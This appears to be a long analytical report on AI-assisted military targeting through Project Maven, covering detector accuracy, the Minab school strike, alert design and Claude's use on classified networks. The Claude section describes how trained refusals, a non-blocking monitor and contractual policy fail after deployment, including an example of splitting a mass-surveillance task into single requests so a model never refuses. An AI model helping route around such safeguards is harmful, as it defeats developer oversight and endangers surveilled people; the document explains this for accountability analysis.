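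A detector examines a video or satellite image, and the platform draws a yellow box around each potential target. Protected sites appear in blue. Objects that score below the threshold get no box, and all the boxes look alike unless the platform displays the scores with them.

CSIS's description of the screen doesn't mention a score beside the box or the age of the image, though users may be able to open both. Even if they saw a score, they would have little official guidance on how to use it. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that there is "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores, uncertainty, auditability" in operations. Pierson, a former NGA director for analysis, wants the military to use more computer vision, so she has no incentive to exaggerate the problem.

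Next, the platform merges the detection with everything else it holds about the place. This saves a great deal of work, since analysts once spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together, according to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven. Palantir's documents call the result a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace", meaning that all users see the same map at the same moment. A correction or a wrong entry can therefore reach every screen at once. But a fact on the map can still be years old. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces hit a school in Minab, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. Blue markings can also be incomplete, because a hospital that nobody has entered on the list looks like any other building.

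A person must then validate the detector's label. In a demonstration in March 2026, Stanley moved a detection into the targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." A doubtful detection and a near-certain one can both become validated targets, and the analyst's view of the difference is lost unless the analyst writes it down.

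The platform then proposes ways to attack the target and ranks them by what CSIS describes as operational criteria, such as time to strike, distance and fuel. None of these measures whether the target is the right one. On time to strike, a missile that arrives in 4 minutes ranks above one that arrives in 20, although the slower missile would leave 16 more minutes to recheck the target. Information about civilians is available in the same interface, but CSIS does not list it among the ranking criteria. The military may consider it in a separate review.

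Once the user has chosen, the order goes out from the same screen, and the user can watch the result on a video feed. The direct link to the Army's artillery software was working by 2023, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). People used to move detections between systems by hand. Each transfer took time and risked a miscopied coordinate, but it also let another person ask what the detection was.

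### Language models that read the detections

Language models were added later and do a different job. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about their own documents, build assistants, and create new functions without writing code. A test of the version Palantir delivers will therefore not cover what a staff officer adds in the field.

Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. This could reveal a build-up that nobody would notice in single images, but a change in the detector's accuracy could also look like a real trend. Suppose a depot always has 100 trucks, and the detector finds 60 of them in clear weather and 30 in snow. A language model that receives only the counts could report that half the trucks had left. To avoid this, the integrator would have to pass on the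 weather and the detector's known error rates along with the counts.

Use of these models rose sharply during the war with Iran. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of the platform rose 89 percent from one month to the next, while the peak daily volume of text the language models processed grew about 45-fold. Anthropic's Claude supplied this capability, but a contract dispute with the Pentagon has since put the arrangement in doubt.

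### Accuracy figures and their dates

The published accuracy figures are old. According to Manson's book, the accuracy of Maven's first generation of models was below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 percent of the time. Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in poor conditions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats that figure for desert terrain but does not describe a new test.

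More recent official statements are about speed. Defense One (2025) reported that NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in May 2025 that the time between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 percent. He attributed this partly to better models, so accuracy has probably improved, but he gave no figure for it. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the agency's detectors as having "high accuracy". The agency has also begun to accredit models against formal criteria and to issue a standard information sheet for them. MeriTalk reported that the agency had accredited two models, one of them from Maven.

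The 60 percent figure helps show how much depends on the person who validates a label, though it is not a sound basis for judging the detectors of late 2026. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 yellow boxes are correct, and that an analyst judges any box correctly 84 percent of the time. The analyst accepts 504 real targets and 64 false ones, so 89 percent of the validated targets are real. If the analyst accepted every box, 60 percent would be real. The analyst's review would help less if the box itself made the object look more like a target.

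Accuracy also depends on how specific the labels are. Pierson notes that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Labels this specific require images that are hard to collect, and the labels go out of date as an enemy modifies or disguises its equipment. A detector can therefore do well in a test of broad categories and still be unfit for choosing targets.

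### Twenty people and a thousand targets

Advocates of Maven often compare a targeting cell that uses it with the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the earlier cell's performance in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the two figures may cover different kinds of staff, since the 20 presumably exclude the engineers and image labellers who made their work possible. The reduction in staff would still be very large if the true ratio were 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

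The Army's next goal was for units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Breaking Defense (2025) reported this as a vision Army leaders were working toward, but Airwars later described it as something Maven could already do. If 20 people split the decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

In the war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a number CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Maven doesn't fully explain the first-day number, which also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how many targets planners had prepared before the war.

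These figures measure output. If the military strikes ten times as many targets at the same error rate, it makes ten times as many mistakes, so the error rate would have to fall by 90 percent to keep the number of mistakes from growing. An error rate of 1 percent would mean 130 wrong targets among 13,000. Stanley plausibly argues that people and machines can reduce errors by checking each other, but the people need enough time to check.

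### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

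The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only this year, in Manson's book.

If this account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. The mistake came when somebody concluded that the people in the vehicle were a threat because it was near a raid. A more accurate vehicle detector would not have prevented that mistake, but without the detection the attack might never have happened. It is unclear what the commander saw or heard about the vehicle before deciding, so nobody can say whether the commander got the idea of a threat from the display or inferred it from the vehicle's position.

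Such detections can also protect soldiers. During another raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed. A commander cannot know in advance which of the two situations a box on the screen represents.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation also compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Airwars has tracked US strikes there since 2007, partly through local reports. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

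| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with so few strikes the difference could be due to chance.

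Several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

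December 2017 is also a problematic dividing line because, if the troops in Somalia disconnected Maven when it first arrived, some of the later strikes happened without it. But Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the number of strikes once people were using it. The comparison can't show how much Maven contributed, and according to the article, other factors also played a part.

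These figures support its more cautious finding that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven's defenders make a reasonable case that it could. One team member argued that earlier use of AI on drone video would have prevented the 2021 Kabul strike that killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in that strike. But the team member's claim is hypothetical, and the Somalia figures don't support it.

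In response to Shabibi's questions, Palantir said Maven's "superior technology is critical" to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, does not address the Somalia figures. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

A better study would compare strikes that began with a Maven detection with strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes began that way, and it may not always know. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped find threats. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian in the strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing"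 whether the strike that killed him was among those the technology officer had described.

The record that Kreps proposes for each recommendation would help answer such questions. NGA has since created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label will help investigators only if it stays attached when someone turns the product into a target.

Official casualty counts cannot replace such a record. The Intercept (2019) reported that US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian harm in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The Intercept (2024) reported that the command had acknowledged killing five civilians there in more than 17 years, and that Airwars thought the real number might be over 30 times higher. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that the command has acknowledged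 106 airstrikes there so far this year.

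## The Minab school strike: warnings that did not stop a target

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. That morning at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for about ten years.

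Before the Minab strike, software reportedly warned senior commanders that the intelligence behind their target list was years old, and they went ahead anyway. The sailors on Gettysburg, by contrast, did not know that their IFF had failed. The wrong label in the Minab case came from a database that people maintain largely by hand, and no trained model is known to have produced it. The case is useful evidence about how an integration layer handles warnings and corrections, but not about the accuracy of AI detectors.

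Satellite images, lists of the victims and video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base are public. Almost everything known about events inside the US military comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

### The dead

Airwars (2026), a monitoring group, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. AP (2026) gives Airwars' upper estimate as 168. In April the Minab County prosecutor withdrew the earlier official figure of 168 and announced a final toll of 156, including a six-month-old foetus.

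Other figures are higher. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites Iranian state media for a toll of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. Someone may have mistaken the earlier total for the number of children. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, cites Iranian officials for a toll of at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts it at about 180. The two lower counts have better support because both come from identifying individual victims.

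Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and at 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, but many parents had not arrived when the missiles struck. A teacher who survived put the first explosion at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Some accounts give an earlier time for the attack, and Iran's education ministry counted three strikes. If the teacher's timing is right, nobody could have studied the damage from the first missile before the second arrived.

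### How the building stayed on the target list

The school building and the base shared one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them. Satellite images examined by Barnes and colleagues show that the watchtowers near the school building were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the US military's database of potential targets, nevertheless sent Central Command a target code that marked the building as military. Officers there used the DIA's data to create the strike coordinates. This account comes from people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry, who also said the DIA had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

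According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. An unnamed US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

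The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. An analyst could therefore enter a correct observation in an approved system without changing the target list. In the terms used for alignment properties, the analyst had corrected one copy of the information while the copy used for targeting stayed wrong.

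Several later checks could have caught the mistake. When the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare them with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes another review of planned targets 24 to 48 hours before an attack, when reviewers can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting or an image comparison for this site. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old.

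Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the old DIA classification would not have revealed the error. As with the two Patriot batteries, approvals do little to confirm one another when they all rely on the same database entry.

A similar mistake happened long before the military had such AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

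Staffing may have mattered in 2026 as well. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places, and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had been updating them. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that this work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. He also said the lists were already well known to be out of date while he worked at the Pentagon. The problem therefore predated the cuts, and nobody has shown that the staff would have reached the Minab entry in time.

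### The warnings

On 7 July CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of their intelligence. The alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior officers reportedly received a message that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", according to Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

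CNN had three unnamed sources for the warnings. Two of them said commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. Cohen's follow-up report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The commanders have not publicly given their version.

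These alerts were about the age of the intelligence, so they gave commanders a reason to doubt every old entry on the list but no particular reason to doubt the one for Minab. The analyst's 2019 note about this building was in the other tool. If someone had connected the two systems, the alert on this entry could have included the words "possible school". A commander in a hurry would have found that much harder to dismiss than a notice that also appeared on many other targets.

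The difference between a general and a specific warning may also matter legally. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security's analysis of the preliminary findings considered it unlikely that a commander would be criminally responsible under the Rome Statute without evidence of a specific warning about the misclassification. A general warning about old data probably doesn't meet that standard. It is more relevant to dereliction of duty under US military law, which can rest on negligence.

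### What part did AI play?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account places the school among the recommended targets, though many readers concluded that AI had picked it.

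Officials told Barnes and colleagues in March that investigators had examined AI models and other data tools as possible causes, and that new technology was probably not to blame. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the base was probably a deliberate target, chosen from a list that people had built over decades. They said the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

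That last argument holds only if somebody would have asked the software to look. A language model that summarises a target file without searching elsewhere will repeat the file's mistake, perhaps in more confident prose. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old DIA code without checking it, the system could have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". Nobody has published evidence that this happened at Minab.

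Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that, even if AI did not create the bad intelligence, it turned that intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to verify it. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but it is a weaker explanation for the strike on a fixed building whose entry had been wrong for about ten years. The pace of the first day can't explain why nobody corrected the entry in 2020 or 2023.

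Speed could still have contributed by lengthening the list of sites to attack. A staff that can attack 1,000 sites on the first day instead of 100 has to go further down its list, probably past the sites it knows best and on to entries it may have reviewed less recently. Whether Minab was such a target depends on its place on the list and on who or what put it there, neither of which is public.

On present evidence, people and a badly maintained database are enough to explain the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

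### What the Pentagon has not published

Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation followed, according to a US official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and reportedly submitted a report in April. Admiral Cooper told lawmakers in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by late September. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

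Analysts did not carry out the usual full intelligence review. After an important strike, the DIA normally examines all the relevant imagery and other intelligence in the third stage of a battle damage assessment. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews from the investigation to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that it was delayed because it had to examine failures going back years. One of the sources said the two could happen together.

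Central Command may have good reasons to keep some intelligence secret. But officers still choosing targets in Iran could have used the interviews to avoid repeating the mistake, and most of them reportedly had no access.

Because the findings are missing, the public also does not know how many targets carried the same warning, whether anyone had to acknowledge it, whether commanders dismissed the warnings one at a time or for the whole list, or whether the software recorded their decision.

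### Advisory alerts and blocking alerts

An *advisory* alert warns the user but lets them continue, while a *blocking* alert stops the next step until someone acts, for example by checking a new image or getting a second approval. The Minab alerts were evidently advisory in practice, since the targets went ahead without the re-check.

Hospitals have some of the best data on how people respond to such warnings, because prescribing software records what doctors do after each one. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were medically reasonable, so the figures don't measure how often doctors were wrong to override an alert.

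Two randomised trials that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010 show how much the type of alert can matter. Both concerned drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with the blood thinner warfarin. In one trial, some doctors got an ordinary passive alert and others got one that required a response. Doctors dropped the order after 28 percent of the passive alerts and 25 percent of the others, so requiring a response made no useful difference. In the other trial, doctors dropped the order 57 percent of the time when an alert came close to blocking it, compared with 14 percent in the control group. But the researchers stopped this trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

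The same trade-off exists in targeting. A blocking alert would have forced someone to look at Minab again, but such alerts could also delay an attack on a missile launcher that is about to fire. Blocking makes the most sense for fixed sites like the naval base, because planners can leave one building out of the first wave, check it and strike it the next day, although they may lose some surprise.

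An alert's usefulness also depends on how many items carry it. Suppose a list has 1,000 fixed targets, 800 of them with records more than five years old. Ten of those 800 sites have since become civilian. One possible flag marks every old record. A narrower flag marks an old record only if the site also shows some sign of civilian use, such as a new fence, a playground or a school listed at that address. The numbers below are invented, and each check takes half an hour.

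| | Old record | Old record and a sign of civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 800 | 40 |
| Civilian sites flagged | 10 | 8 |
| Civilian sites missed | 0 | 2 |
| Share of flagged targets that are civilian | 1.25 percent | 20 percent |
| Time to check them all | 400 hours | 20 hours |

With the broad flag, a flagged target picked at random has a 79 in 80 chance of still being military, so dismissing the warning will nearly always seem harmless. But by the cost rule for thresholds, skipping the check makes sense only if hitting a civilian site is less than 80 times as bad as spending half an hour on a check. Eighty checks would take one analyst 40 hours and prevent one wrongful strike on average. Forty analysts could check all 800 targets in ten hours.

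Letting the narrow flag block targets is much easier, because it would hold up only 40. It misses two civilian sites, so the military would still need to check the other 760 old records when it had time, starting with the sites where a mistake would kill the most people. The two flags work better together than either does alone, and software could block the 40 targets while marking the rest as advisory.

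### Did commanders stop noticing the warnings?

People who hear many false alarms may respond less to later ones, which is called habituation or, more loosely, alarm fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined this among 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, but they did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. The number of alerts at once seemed to matter more than months of exposure.

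There is no public evidence that habituation caused the Minab strike. CNN's sources instead described senior officers who understood the warnings and chose speed. A louder sound or a larger red box can help someone who has stopped noticing a warning, but neither will do much for a commander who has read the warning and wants the list finished.

When officers override a warning deliberately, it matters more who has the authority to continue and whether they have to explain their decision. At Minab, the officers who reportedly bypassed the warnings were also under pressure to deliver targets. One remedy would be to require agreement from someone who isn't responsible for the timetable, such as a senior intelligence officer. That would slow some urgent attacks, and commanders could fairly object to sharing a decision for which they alone will answer. A weaker rule would leave the decision with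 the commander but require a name, a time and a written reason for each target.

Either rule would fail if an officer could dismiss every warning on a list with a single button. Having to override 800 warnings separately would at least make the officer see the name of each site, but the officer would soon start repeating the same reasons. This is another argument for blocking only a small group of high-risk targets.

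The record that Kreps proposes for each recommendation would need an extra entry for each dismissed warning. Central Command could have used such a record that day to see how many other targets had been approved despite the same warning, before the next wave of attacks, though the record could not by itself have saved the children in Minab. Some commanders may resist it because it would also create evidence against the people who approved those targets.

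### What Central Command has changed

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises Bloomberg's September reporting on the military's response. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command has also added more open-source information and strengthened how it reviews and refreshes planned targets before a strike.

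| Reported fault | Reported change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed the school as military | Maven can flag conflicting evidence | Maven cannot correct the official database |
| The 2019 note was in a separate tool | More open-source information in targeting | No announced link between that tool and the database |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Stronger review before strikes | No public rule on who may override a flag |
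| Work on the no-strike lists stopped | None | The lists may still be out of date |

If the new checks work as described, they would probably have flagged the Minab school. The school had been online for years, and its playground and new entrances were visible from above. Connecting Maven to public maps and recent images is a sensible use of AI, and it could find in minutes what several rounds of human review had missed. It would be less reliable at detecting a family sheltering in a disused barracks, because the family might leave no trace online and the building might look the same from space.

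Because Maven can't change the official database, an analyst who accepts its flag still has to get the entry corrected there. Until then, any other system or headquarters that uses the database will receive the old label. The analyst's note had the same limitation in 2019, but Maven's flag appears in the software where people plan the strike, so they are far more likely to see it.

They may also see many more flags. If the AI check had the same error rates as the truck detector at its loose setting, it would flag about 59 of the same 1,000 targets, nine of them correctly. That is much better than 800 warnings about old data, and a staff could check all 59 in about 30 hours. But if commanders can disregard these flags, as they reportedly disregarded the earlier ones, the nine correctly flagged buildings could remain on the strike list.

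## Claude and other language models on classified networks

Anthropic's Claude was running inside Maven when the war began, though nobody has shown that a language model put the Minab school on the target list. Claude can decline requests, and Anthropic's contracts limited military use. Claude's use in Maven is the best-documented case of what happens to refusals and usage policies once an integrator has built a model into a larger system.

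### From the developer to the user

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of the arrangement is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Much of the technical detail is the company's own description, given by its head of public sector, but the government did not rebut it and relied on part of it.

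The model's refusals come from the first stage, when Anthropic trains it. They are learned tendencies, so an officer or integrator cannot look them up in a list of rules.

The government version can respond differently from the commercial one. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The prompts are not public, but the agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and a model built for everyone cannot easily distinguish its staff from other users. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

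Before a new model goes into operation, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

Palantir then connects the model to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). An integrator typically writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, chooses which documents and tools the model can access, and decides what the software does with the answer. An officer who types one line into Maven may therefore send the model several pages, most of them written by somebody else.

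Other models have taken different routes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reached classified systems through Microsoft's cloud, and Defense Llama, which Scale AI made by training Meta's Llama 3 further for military planning. Because Scale AI, the integrator, changed the model itself, testing Meta's original would not reliably show how Defense Llama behaves.

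### What Anthropic can see and change

Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What it does in Claude Gov | What Anthropic can do after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model | Decline requests that the model recognises as harmful | Train a new model to replace it |
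| Monitoring | In software beside the model | Records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything | Nothing, and it cannot read the scores |
| Usage policy | In contracts with partner platforms | Binds people, with no technical enforcement | Object, if it learns of a breach |

Suppose an analyst used Claude Gov to build profiles of thousands of Americans. The usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and the monitor might give every prompt a high risk score, but neither would stop the work or alert Anthropic. Only the model's training to refuse such requests could interrupt the work, and only if the prompts made the purpose clear. If the analyst asked for one profile at a time, the model might never refuse.

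Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it learns how the military uses Claude only if somebody tells it. An Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a particular operation while talking to a military software vendor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later cited the remark as a reason to distrust the company. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the operation's legality or Claude's ability to do the task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

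Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. The copy on the classified network stays unchanged until the Pentagon approves a replacement. This protects commanders from unexpected changes to the model during an operation. But if analysts discover that Claude regularly misreads a certain kind of report, telling Anthropic will not fix the copy they are using. Palantir could probably respond faster by changing the model's instructions, though that would only work around the fault.

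### What Claude did in Maven

Public accounts disagree about Claude's part in targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on that helps synchronise Maven's other modules and does not directly recommend targets. It adds that Maven was already combining data and assessing bomb damage before it had any language model. Klare writes that Claude "was merged with" Maven in late 2024, and that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after an attack. The reports cited by The Decoder say Claude itself suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

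In Manson's book, quoted by CSIS, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Sean Batir, the agency's former chief technology officer for Maven, said the models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Those tasks go beyond passing on other modules' results, but Batir was describing what language models can do, not what Claude did in Iran.

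The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an officer types "show me the missile batteries near the coast, most urgent first". Claude turns the request into a database search, another module ranks the results, and Claude presents the list. The officer could reasonably say that Claude suggested the targets, while an engineer could say that Claude only coordinated the software that suggested them.

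Which description is right affects how much a refusal could achieve.

| Task given to the model | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|
| Turn a question into a database search | That search, though the officer can still use the map's own filters |
| Present a list that another module ranked | The presentation, while the list stays in the system |
| Draft a plan of attack | The draft, until a person writes one |

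If Claude mostly does the first two tasks, its refusals would delay an officer by a few minutes. They would matter more if it drafts plans, because somebody would have to do the work Claude refused and might ask why it refused.

A model can evaluate only the information that the integration layer passes to it. The US target record for the Minab school listed the site as part of a naval base, which is a lawful target. Even a model that refuses to help attack schools would have had no reason to refuse based on that record.

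### The dispute over two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop all its remaining restrictions except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

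Neither limit clearly covered how Maven was being used, since a person approved each strike. How much the first limit would prevent depends on how a contract defines autonomy, because an officer who accepts a target every minute or so still formally makes the decision.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The military had up to six months to switch, and Claude was still in Maven when the war with Iran began the next day, 28 February.

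Federal law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have reached opposite results on them. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei two days after writing the memo that called Anthropic a threat, in which he said, "I think we are very close here."

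In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would.

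Replacing Claude has been slow. In early March, the Pentagon ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but it was evidently still removing them in late September. Michael explained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. CSIS found it unclear which of these models, if any, would run in Maven.

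### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor who can withhold or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on during an attack.

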